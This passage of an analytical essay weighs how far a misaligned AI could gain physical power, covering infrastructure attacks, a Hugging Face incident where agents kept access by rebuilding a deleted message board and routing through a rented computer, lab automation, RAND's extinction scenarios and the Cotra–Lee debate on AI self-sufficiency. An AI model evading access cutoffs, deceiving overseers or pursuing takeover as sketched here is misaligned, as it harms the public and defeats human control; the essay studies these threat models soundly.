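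If intruders reach the controls, staff can often take over by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers went to the substations, operated the switches manually and restored the supply within hours. This works only where the equipment still has manual controls and the company still employs people who can use them. A company that automates to save money can lose either one.

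Machines take longer to repair than data. Hugging Face could rebuild its servers within days, but a large power transformer can take more than a year to replace. Iran replaced its centrifuges and went on enriching uranium, so even a very successful attack on machinery caused only a delay. An attack on many plants at once would be worse, because the owners would compete for the same spare parts and engineers.

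These limits protect better against lasting control than against disruption. The agents at Hugging Face had an administrator's powers for less than two days before the company cut off their access. An AI that wanted to use a power station would have to keep the operators from cutting off its access for months, while relying on people to maintain the turbines. Causing a blackout is much easier, and might be enough for an AI that wanted to threaten a government or distract people while it did something else.

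An AI could also gain lasting control of machinery without breaking in if the owners installed it themselves. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, with several partners, expect AI to improve efficiency and save money in industrial plants. They also warn that it could bypass safety processes, or that its model of the plant could gradually become inaccurate. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for evaluating language models and agents in power systems. Testing agents there first is sensible, but one that passed and was installed would have legitimate access to the controls, so the operators would have no break-in to detect.

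### What the agents could not replace

No robot took part in any of these attacks. A hijacked robot would have been of little use to the agents at Hugging Face, because it would have been just another replaceable machine on the network. For any single machine they used, the answer to the first question of the replacement test is fairly clearly yes. They built a second message board after OpenAI erased the first. When Hugging Face rejected connections from OpenAI's servers, they connected through a computer that another company's customer was renting.

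In a sandbox with no network connection, the agents would have failed their exam and harmed no one. They depended on computers that other people had built, connected and kept powered, and on flaws those people hadn't noticed.

On the second question, the networks would still be dangerous to some extent with different software in charge, because a human thief could have used the same exposed login details. The centrifuges at Natanz are more like the boiler valve, because under their ordinary program they would have kept spinning at their usual speed.

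An AI that breaks into a network can use only the pumps, motors and servers that are already there. People made these for other purposes, and they may not suit the AI's plans. If it needed a new weapon or a new kind of machine, it would have to invent one.

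## Invention: what software can work out and what must be tried in a laboratory

In the best-known story of an AI gaining power through its inventions, the AI needs only an email account, laboratories that take orders from strangers, and one gullible person. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told the story in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

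Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks about a million times faster than a person. It first solves the protein folding problem, which means predicting a protein's shape from the order of its building blocks. Shape largely determines what a protein does, so the AI can then design proteins that fit together into tiny machines. It emails the designs to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and post them. Someone the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled receives the parcels and combines the contents without knowing what they are for. This produces a crude molecular machine that takes instructions and builds a better one, which then builds an even better one. In his scenario, all this might take about a week.

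At the AI's speed, a week amounts to roughly 19,000 years of thinking. Yudkowsky says that with so much time he might come up with a better plan, so it would be unfair to hold him to the details. But a week gives the laboratories only enough time to make one batch and have a courier deliver it, with hardly any time for a second attempt, so the AI has to predict how its molecules will behave well enough that the first ones work. If the machine had 20 parts and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working as designed, the whole machine would have about a 12 per cent chance of working. For even odds, each part would need a chance of about 97 per cent.

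If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that a couple of assistants with laboratory access might be enough. The AI's predictions would not have to be right the first time, because the assistants could report that a version had failed and try another. But this plan relies more on people's cooperation, since the assistants might have to keep working for months and would have far more time to wonder what the project was for than somebody who opens a few parcels.

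The first step of the 2008 story has largely happened. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins so well that two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Molecular machines did not follow a week later, but this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky because AlphaFold is a specialised program with no plans of its own. It is more informative that AlphaFold learned from specialised data that people had collected over decades, as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* explains. It can predict a shape without a new experiment because laboratories had already done a great many.

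### Mathematics without a laboratory

AI systems have recently made much faster progress in mathematics, where researchers don't have to wait for anything to grow, than in biology. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot.

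International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately. It also lists a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that mathematicians had been asking since the 1940s.

Software can do much of the checking too. A computer can verify each step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If every family has one main result, a computer can check about 156 of them, and people must still check the other 216 or so. OpenAI acknowledges that the unchecked proofs may contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of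 a sign error in a proof, leaving 719. It has also revised another 14.

A computer check in Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether somebody else had the idea first. In August OpenAI had published a smaller set of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each with a Lean certificate. Experts who studied it complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, Scientific American reports.

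There is also some doubt about how much the model did alone. OpenAI said that nearly every paper in the October release came from one prompt to one AI agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. People chose the problems and decided which results to publish, and a person edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it easier to read. The proofs that Lean has accepted are equally valid however much help the model had.

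In mathematics, the Future of Life Institute's claim that a bodiless AI might out-invent human researchers now looks quite plausible. A wrong proof takes a few hours of computing, and the model can begin another immediately. But a misaligned AI could do little harm with most theorems. Codebreaking is the obvious exception, because an attack on a cipher can consist entirely of calculation until it opens a file. To invent a new material or medicine, the AI would have to find out how actual matter behaves.

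### An enzyme with no known function

Two weeks before the mathematics release, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced a discovery in biology. The company had asked a large group of agents running on Claude to search a database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. (RNA is a close chemical relative of DNA that cells use for many jobs, including carrying genetic instructions.)

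About 950 agents searched for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for enzymes of this type and chose 20 for a closer look, work that Anthropic says would have taken an expert weeks or even months. One agent noticed a stretch of repeating DNA beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

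Ordinary search programs sort genes by features a programmer has chosen in advance, so they miss oddities nobody foresaw. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that Claude avoided this limitation by reading the DNA directly and recognising that the repeats were unusual. The researchers call the new system ART.

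The agent then filed a report for human scientists, who did all the experiments. They began with data from another team, which in 2022 had recorded the RNA that one of these viruses produced during an infection but had not examined ART. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules, and confirmed this with their own test in bacteria. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that anyone could edit genes with it. Nobody knows what ART is for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding preliminary but suggested that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism.

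Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said he had made essentially the same finding first, in unpublished research. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre says he gave Claude analyses and drafts of his dissertation through a private account.

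Mestre doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took the work, and says he couldn't prove it. He says information about the research might have reached the model through its training. He thinks it more likely that people brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than Anthropic's description suggests. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

His second explanation is partly plausible. Four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, as the biochemist Ilya Finkelstein points out, and choosing to search for reverse transcriptases was already an expert decision. Yoon and colleagues say the records of the agents' sessions show Claude noticing the repeats on its own, which is evidence against this explanation. But the records don't establish whether training had prepared the model to find the repeats interesting.

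The dispute matters more to Mestre than to the question of what an AI could invent without a body. If Claude needed no help, software can do in a day a search that would take an expert weeks. If it benefited from the Copenhagen research, a model can get the results of laboratory work because scientists type them into it, which might suit a misaligned AI even better. In either case the search produced a puzzle, and Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work comes between finding an interesting pattern and having useful knowledge, according to Scripps News.

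### Novices at the bench

The stories about molecules and assistants also require somebody to do the manual work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much chatbots help beginners do this work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Half, chosen at random, could use the Internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the chatbots' usual safety filters. The others could use the Internet but not AI.

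The participants attempted five tasks, using safe materials, that together simulated producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training but no technical help. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of 77 people in the chatbot group did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

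So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a benefit from chatbots. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without chatbots and 40 per cent with them. At the actual rates, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They later pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines data with prior assumptions. They estimated that chatbots made a participant 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots could therefore have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. The best guess is a modest benefit, partly because the chatbot users got further at nearly every stage. They also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Both groups, however, said YouTube was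 the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling equipment is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The models tested are now old. The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available for only the last two weeks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do.

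Repeating the trial with newer models would still mostly test the participants' manual skill. The researchers decided what everybody would make, supplied the target sequences and stocked the laboratory with the right materials (and some wrong ones), so the chatbots didn't have to invent anything. A participant with perfect advice could still fail by contaminating the cells, and a brilliant original design wouldn't have counted. The trial therefore provides some evidence about an AI that has to rely on an untrained accomplice, but very little about one that sends its designs to professionals, as Yudkowsky's does.

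A better test of designs came in August 2026, when Anthropic asked two Claude models to design proteins that would attach tightly to particular target molecules, which is often the first step towards a drug. Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. The models succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio*. This is close to the first half of Yudkowsky's story, in which an AI designs proteins and outside firms make them.

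It doesn't show that the AI could do without experiments, though. The models produced 1,320 designs, an average of 88 per target, so no particular design had to work. A protein that sticks to something is also much simpler than a machine that follows instructions and builds other machines. In a more ambitious project, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute built nearly 300 biological designs written by AI models, and 16 worked, according to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society.

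### Laboratories that software can run

An AI that could operate a laboratory directly would not need a novice or a contract. Drug companies have used robots for years to measure out liquids and move samples, but a language model can now choose the next experiment after seeing the results of the last one.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described such a system in February 2026. GPT-5 designed experiments, robots carried them out, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. TecnoAndroid reports that this loop cut the cost of producing proteins by 40 per cent. In a later test at Carnegie Mellon University, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 operated several instruments, rejected its first result as not good enough, and ran a second experiment without human intervention that met the required standard.

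| Project in 2026 | What the software did | What did the physical work | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Designed experiments and learned from the results | Laboratory robots | Chose the goal, built and supplied the laboratory |
| Carnegie Mellon | Operated instruments, judged the data, tried again | Connected instruments | Set up the equipment and the standard to meet |
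| Claude's protein designs | Chose where to attach, designed and refined proteins | Two outside companies | Chose the targets, controlled access and computing |
| ART | Searched the database and reported an oddity | Anthropic's scientists | Set the search, did every experiment |

The 40 per cent saving is impressive, but robots are well suited to this kind of improvement. Cost is a single number, and the experimenters could change the recipe and repeat much the same procedure many times. Finding out what ART does could take a series of different experiments, and somebody has to invent and set up each one. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are nowhere near able to do the fiddly, one-off jobs that a good student does almost by instinct.

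They may get there sooner with better software in charge. In August Anthropic introduced a common command format that lets Claude operate microscopes, robot arms and other equipment from different manufacturers without new programming for each one. The format doesn't help much when a tube is stuck or supplies run out, and at present a person deals with both.

### How much do experiments slow an AI down?

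The argument that experiments limit the speed of invention is partly arithmetic. Suppose a project takes R rounds, and in each round somebody spends a time d on the design and a time w on making and testing it. The total time is then

T = R × (d + w)

Thinking faster reduces only d. The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on the other two terms.

| Situation | Rounds | Design per round | Laboratory work per round | Total |
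|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 10 | 1 week | 3 weeks | 40 weeks |
| AI designs instantly | 10 | none | 3 weeks | 30 weeks |
| AI also predicts better and needs fewer rounds | 4 | none | 3 weeks | 12 weeks |
| The laboratory also works twice as fast | 4 | none | 1.5 weeks | 6 weeks |

If an AI thinks a million times faster than the human team but needs as many experiments, it saves a quarter of the time. People who expect rapid invention therefore have to explain how it would need fewer or shorter rounds of experiments, and they have several good answers.

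In simulation, the AI tests designs on a computer and sends only the best to the laboratory. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that, in under four weeks, one of the company's models made more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times faster on average. A designer could then try about four times as many candidates in the same time on the same computers. But faster programs can still give wrong answers, and finding their mistakes takes measurements. Anthropic announced the faster programs together with a competition that will test more than 5,000 protein designs in a laboratory.

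Another answer is to run trials in parallel. An AI that can't predict which design will work can order many at once and let the laboratory find out in a single round. Suppose each design has the success rate of the Stanford and Arc project, about 1 in 19. If the designs succeed or fail independently, ordering 55 gives a 95 per cent chance that at least one works:

1 − (1 − 16/300)⁵⁵ ≈ 0.95

The weak point is the assumption that the 55 are independent. If they all depend on the same mistaken belief about how cells behave, they will all fail, and the AI will have spent its money to learn one thing. CAS also notes that as designs get longer, the number that people must build and screen rises much faster than the amount of computing needed. Laboratory work would then keep growing even as the computing became easier.

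Contract laboratories can do all this work. A small company without its own laboratory can order proteins and tests from several firms, so an AI with money might do the same. If it split the order among them, no single firm would see the whole project. But each firm would have an invoice and a delivery address, and some laboratories screen what customers ask them to make.

An AI could also learn from other people's past experiments. Anthropic's scientists learned something new about ART from measurements that had been available for four years. The published record must contain much more that nobody has had time to notice, and an AI that reads very fast would have time to find it. I think sceptics underrate this part of Yudkowsky's picture more than any other.

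However intelligent an AI was, it would still have to wait a month to see an effect that takes a month to appear. But a misaligned AI that didn't care about safety could skip many of the trials and approvals that delay a new drug, because it would only have to find out whether its invention worked.

The replies make a project of months look more plausible than one of years, at least for an invention that resembles things people already know how to make, but they don't make a single week plausible. The best designs of 2026 still came in batches that were mostly failures or that somebody had to sort in a laboratory, and they were for much simpler things than a self-improving molecular machine. A far more capable AI might predict much better, but nobody yet knows how much of chemistry and biology it could work out from existing data.

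No particular laboratory is essential under the replacement test, because an AI that lost one contract laboratory could send its order to another. Without any laboratory at all, the AI could still prove theorems and search databases, but it couldn't find out which of its designs worked. Laboratories can also be dangerous even when no AI is advising the people who use them.

The AI would need people to stock the laboratories, repair the robots and keep the electricity on for as long as its experiments continued. Any plan that began by killing those people with a pathogen would make it hard to continue the experiments.

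## Upkeep: could AI systems survive without people?

An AI with no robot of its own still depends on chips, cooling pumps and power stations that people maintain. If a misaligned AI killed those people, the electricity would soon fail and the AI would stop running. This is a serious objection to the idea that the danger lies in the software, because intelligence alone wouldn't keep the hardware working. An AI might know exactly which transformer had burned out but have nobody to replace it.

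### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 the American research institute RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes its method in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity, and then tried to describe one. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count catastrophes that left enough people to rebuild.

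This method avoids guessing the probability of extinction, since one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. It is less informative if no scenario is convincing, because the team examined three kinds of threat (nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate) and an AI might find a fourth.

Nuclear war was the least likely of the three to kill everyone. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, lists three ways an AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give it a part in the decision to launch, it could deceive the people who decide, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. The damage would be the same whoever ordered the launch. Vermeer writes that the world's roughly 12,000 warheads could not hit everyone or make all farmland radioactive, and that the fires would produce less ash than the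 meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The report found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

A pandemic was harder to dismiss. Vermeer's arithmetic begins with a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of a world population of eight billion:

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000 survivors

He thinks a few thousand people might be enough to revive the species. A disease that infected everyone would have to kill 99.99995 per cent of them to leave only 4,000 alive. This calculation makes extinction look almost impossible by treating the survivors as if they all lived in one place. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would have 100 people left, and they would have to find each other and then find food. The report itself says that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

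The team also thought that deliberate design might bring the death rate close to 100 per cent. The main obstacle would then be communities that had isolated themselves when they heard the news. An AI would still have to reach them, but the infrastructure it now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" before then, according to the passages in The Sociable. The team doesn't say this scenario is likely, but doesn't rule it out.

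The report does not count ordinary climate change as an extinction threat, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat that could refute its hypothesis, though it finds AI's role unclear. Anyone attempting this would need a large chemical industry and would have to evade international monitoring.

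### Four requirements, one of them plainly physical

The report concludes that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity. The second and third columns below are an addition.

| What the AI would need | Is it physical? | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No | Faulty training, or an owner's instructions |
| Integration with key cyber-physical systems (machinery that computers control) | Partly, since the access is digital but the machinery is not | Existing plants, vehicles and laboratories |
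| The ability to survive and operate without human maintainers | Yes | Robots far better and more numerous than today's |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | No, although it gets physical work done | The people it persuades |

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI lacking any one of these four abilities would fail. He considers each extinction scenario immensely challenging, but he thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He doesn't want to stop AI development. He recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on heat-trapping gases and better pandemic surveillance. All but the research would help whether the attacker was an AI or a government.

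AI systems have already deceived people and broken into computers in experiments and real incidents, but none has come close to maintaining its own power supply.

### What self-sufficiency would take

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, defines this missing ability more exactly in a January 2026 post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She describes a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them. If every human suddenly died, these systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely.

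To survive without people, AI systems would have to maintain existing infrastructure, which means replacing worn parts in power stations and repairing the roofs of data centres. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power stations. Over longer periods, they would need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection against rare events such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage electricity grids.

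The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI could do in principle. Suppose an AI could run a power station perfectly, but the owners still employed human crews. If the crews died, the AI might not be able to get enough robots there before the station failed. Cotra thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

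Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about driverless cars and delivery robots, thinks physical change takes much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. His median forecast is fifty years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

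Lee's favourite example is Starship's lunch-delivery robot, a small box on wheels that travelled at four miles an hour. He saw the robots in use at a university six years before the debate. They worked well and didn't seem to need any further breakthrough, so he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs and thin profits held them back. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from the first good humanoid robot to a hundred million or a billion affordable ones.

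The interviewer, Clara Collier, objected that automating a chip factory would be far more profitable than automating lunch. Lee wasn't sure, because replacing the workers would save their wages but would make the factory much more valuable only if the workers were what limited its output. Cotra replied that demand for AI chips already exceeded the supply from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so there would be strong pressure to build more factories and find a way to run them.

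### Hands and repairs

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Cotra thinks the main problem is poor software. If so, better AI could get much more out of existing robots.

Lee blames the hardware more, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements, so picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Collier mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so robots have no such data to learn from. Others answer that driverless cars manage without a human eye by adding radar and laser measurements to their cameras.

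Lee himself weakened the argument about hands. He said that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. But someone would have to make those changes before the robots could do the work.

His argument about repairs is harder to get around. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A fleet of robots can keep up its numbers without people only if

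s × L > C

where L is the number of hours a robot works before it wears out, and C is the number of hours of robot work that go into its replacement, counting the parts and raw materials. The remaining term, s, is the share of the fleet's time left for making robots after it has kept the power stations and data centres going.

Suppose building a replacement robot takes 1,000 hours of robot work and the fleet can spare a tenth of its time for it. Each robot then has to last 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous work. A robot that failed for good after a week would last about a sixtieth of that time. A worn motor would matter much less if another robot could change it in ten minutes. Better software could reduce the work each replacement takes and waste less of the fleet's time. It could also design a more durable motor, but somebody would have to run the motor for a long time to find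 out how durable it was.

### What the textbooks leave out

Lee also asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working again. The workers would have taken with them their tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge that people use but have never written down. For example, a technician in Taiwan may know that a particular machine needs unusual settings to avoid a fault.

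Cotra gave two answers. Companies could make money by automating that technician's work, so they would have trained AI systems on it before anybody disappeared. Or the AI systems might be such good learners that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The second answer depends on how long the learning takes, because the AI's existing chips would be failing in the meantime. If 10 per cent of them failed each year and none could be replaced, the AI would still have 59 per cent after five years but only 12 per cent after twenty. An AI that could relearn chip-making in five years would probably survive, while one that needed Lee's decades might not. Electricity is more urgent, because a data centre needs it every second.

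Collier pointed out that chip-making also depends on thousands of suppliers whose work is less profitable to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of that work, much as language models learned coding, essay-writing and history at about the same time from one broad collection of text. That may happen, but the text was already on the Internet, and nobody has a comparable record of how physical tasks feel, such as tightening a corroded bolt.

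### From tens of millions of people to thousands

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Lee didn't dispute this, but neither had a count. Cotra would like somebody to record what people and machines do at every stage of the production chain, and to track how many people could die without affecting the AI.

She thinks the number matters because an AI that needs tens of millions of people has to keep a large society running. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, it might find enough willing helpers, or coerce people into helping.

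If the work now takes 20 million people, robots would have to do 99.99 per cent of it to bring that number down to 2,000. If they did 99 per cent, the rest would still take 200,000 people.

Lee doubts that thousands of people would ever be enough, because the remaining jobs are so spread out. Somebody has to be at a mine in Chile when a robot there gets stuck, and somebody else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable. Suppose the AI relied on 20,000 mines, ports, substations and factories, and each needed one person on hand at all times. Covering every hour of the week takes just over four full-time workers, so the AI would need more than 80,000 people, however little each did.

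The workers might not need much skill. Cotra imagines people wearing head-mounted cameras, with an AI telling them what to do through earpieces. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, and he hoped they wouldn't put up with it. Luna's clerks in San Francisco already work under an AI's direction on a very small scale, and they sometimes ignore its instructions.

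### Chip factories without workers

A strike at Samsung in the spring of 2026 gave some idea of how much chip factories still need people. During one night shift at the company's site in Pyeongtaek, output of memory chips fell by 18 per cent and output of chips made for other companies by 58 per cent, according to Rambler's *Забастовка в Южной Корее ударила по производству чипов Samsung*, a Russian summary of a Reuters report. The figures come from the union, and Samsung would not confirm them. Other shifts could make up some of the loss.

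Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026) attributes the difference to the greater automation of the memory factories. The 18 per cent fall is weak evidence that such a factory could almost run by itself, because a shift lasts only a few hours and people had stocked the factory and serviced its machines beforehand. The losses would presumably have grown as machines broke down and supplies ran out.

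Samsung reached an expensive pay agreement with its workers, then sped up an existing plan to make chips without them by 2030. It has already converted some of its packaging lines, which put finished chips into protective cases. The company says production staff on those lines fell by about 85 per cent and equipment failures by almost 90 per cent. These lines are a small part of its operations, and packaging is a different process from etching circuits.

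Getting from 20 million people to about 1,500 would take five successive cuts of 85 per cent across the whole chain of production. Later cuts would tend to be harder, since companies usually automate the easy jobs first.

Machines already do most of the routine work in the newest chip factories. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* reports that the most advanced cleanrooms, in places such as Taiwan and Arizona, have hardly anybody in them. The European company STMicroelectronics plans to use more than 100 humanoid robots because its factories are old. Its first robot loads wafers into machines, which newer factories do with specialised equipment.

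Maintenance is less advanced. In September 2026 Samsung set up a team to develop robots for its chip factories. Maintenance will probably be the team's first target, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* (2026). Contractors and engineers do that work now. The team is still planning the robots' routes and standardising procedures, because parts are in different places on different machines. Samsung had presented a video of its ambitions in March, according to 아시아경제's *삼성, 휴머노이드 투입한 '자율형 팹' 선언* (2026). In the video, a wheeled robot brings a part to a humanoid, which then inspects a faulty machine.

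Samsung and two competitors are also discussing a common charger for factory robots. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* says that people still unpack products and move materials between floors even in modern factories, and push wafers on carts in older ones. The rivals' cooperation supports Cotra's view that there is strong commercial pressure to automate, but they are still working out how the robots will charge, which supports Lee's view of how long automation will take.

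Cotra said that if her forecast is right, she would expect robots to take over more of the chain within a few years. Chip-makers are moving in that direction. Lee also expects more automation, but mainly by specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and leave the rest to a person. He would change his mind if humanoids began to replace people across many kinds of work, which hasn't happened yet.

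An automated factory would also still depend on the people who supply it. In June 2026, a strike by concrete-mixer drivers disrupted the construction of chip factories in South Korea (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). Samsung's new robots would not have helped, because they are for use inside the factories.

### How fast could machines build more machines?

Lee's forecast would look too cautious if robots started building the factories that make robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, describes three phases of such growth.

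| Phase | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following an AI's instructions | About ten times the physical output within a few years |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots | The robots and factories double about once a year |
| Manufacturing with atomic precision | Machines far too small to see | Doubling in days or weeks |

The first phase needs no advance in robots. AI systems would plan the work, find faults and tell each worker what to do next, so that an average worker performed more like an excellent one. David Manheim objected that the estimate is based on a bell curve of workers' ability, when the best may be many times better than average. If so, AI direction could raise output even more. But the best workers may owe some of their success to manual skill or better equipment, which instructions through an earpiece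 can't provide.

The third phase relies partly on a comparison with living things, some of which reproduce very quickly. A reader questioned why biology should set an upper limit on speed, since evolution doesn't necessarily find the fastest design. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill still discuss doubling times as short as a week. These would require the kind of molecular machinery Yudkowsky imagined, which nobody knows how to build.

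Lee and Forethought disagree more about when growth in the second phase could start than about how fast it would be. If a million capable robots doubled in number every year, there would be about a billion after ten years. Lee estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to reach a hundred million or a billion.

Output has doubled within a year before, at least for single products. Denain and Rivière found that American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but building the industry from almost nothing still took four years. Tesla's factory in Shanghai made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, although comparable projects outside China usually take two years or more. People ran all of these industries, and Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility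 of robots building robots, which could speed up growth.

A wartime government can also move workers and steel from other industries into aircraft production. A self-sufficient AI would have to expand every industry it depended on, including the slowest to grow. New chip factories take years to build and bring into use, so a chip shortage could limit robot production even if the robot factories doubled every year.

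People would have to do much of the early work. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 very large factories. Building the factories would take around 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. Companies could build everything an AI needed to become self-sufficient in public, because the robots were profitable, so the AI might not need a secret plan.

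### What dependence on people protects against

An AI that is trying to keep itself running has a good reason not to kill the people who maintain its power supply. This protects against deliberate extinction as long as the AI can't replace those workers. The protection would weaken as capable robots spread, especially if millions of them were "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, as RAND warns in a separate paper.

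AI systems' dependence on human upkeep also protects against some accidental disasters. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which nobody intends to kill everyone, but robots take over nearly all paid work and become most of the economy's customers. Land then earns more from solar panels than from crops, so farmland disappears and most people starve. The starvation would be limited while the machines still needed human mechanics. RAND concluded that extinction wouldn't be plausible unless somebody was trying to cause it, but it didn't examine this scenario. The scenario has robots in common use from 2027, which already looks much too early, though the mechanism doesn't depend on the date.

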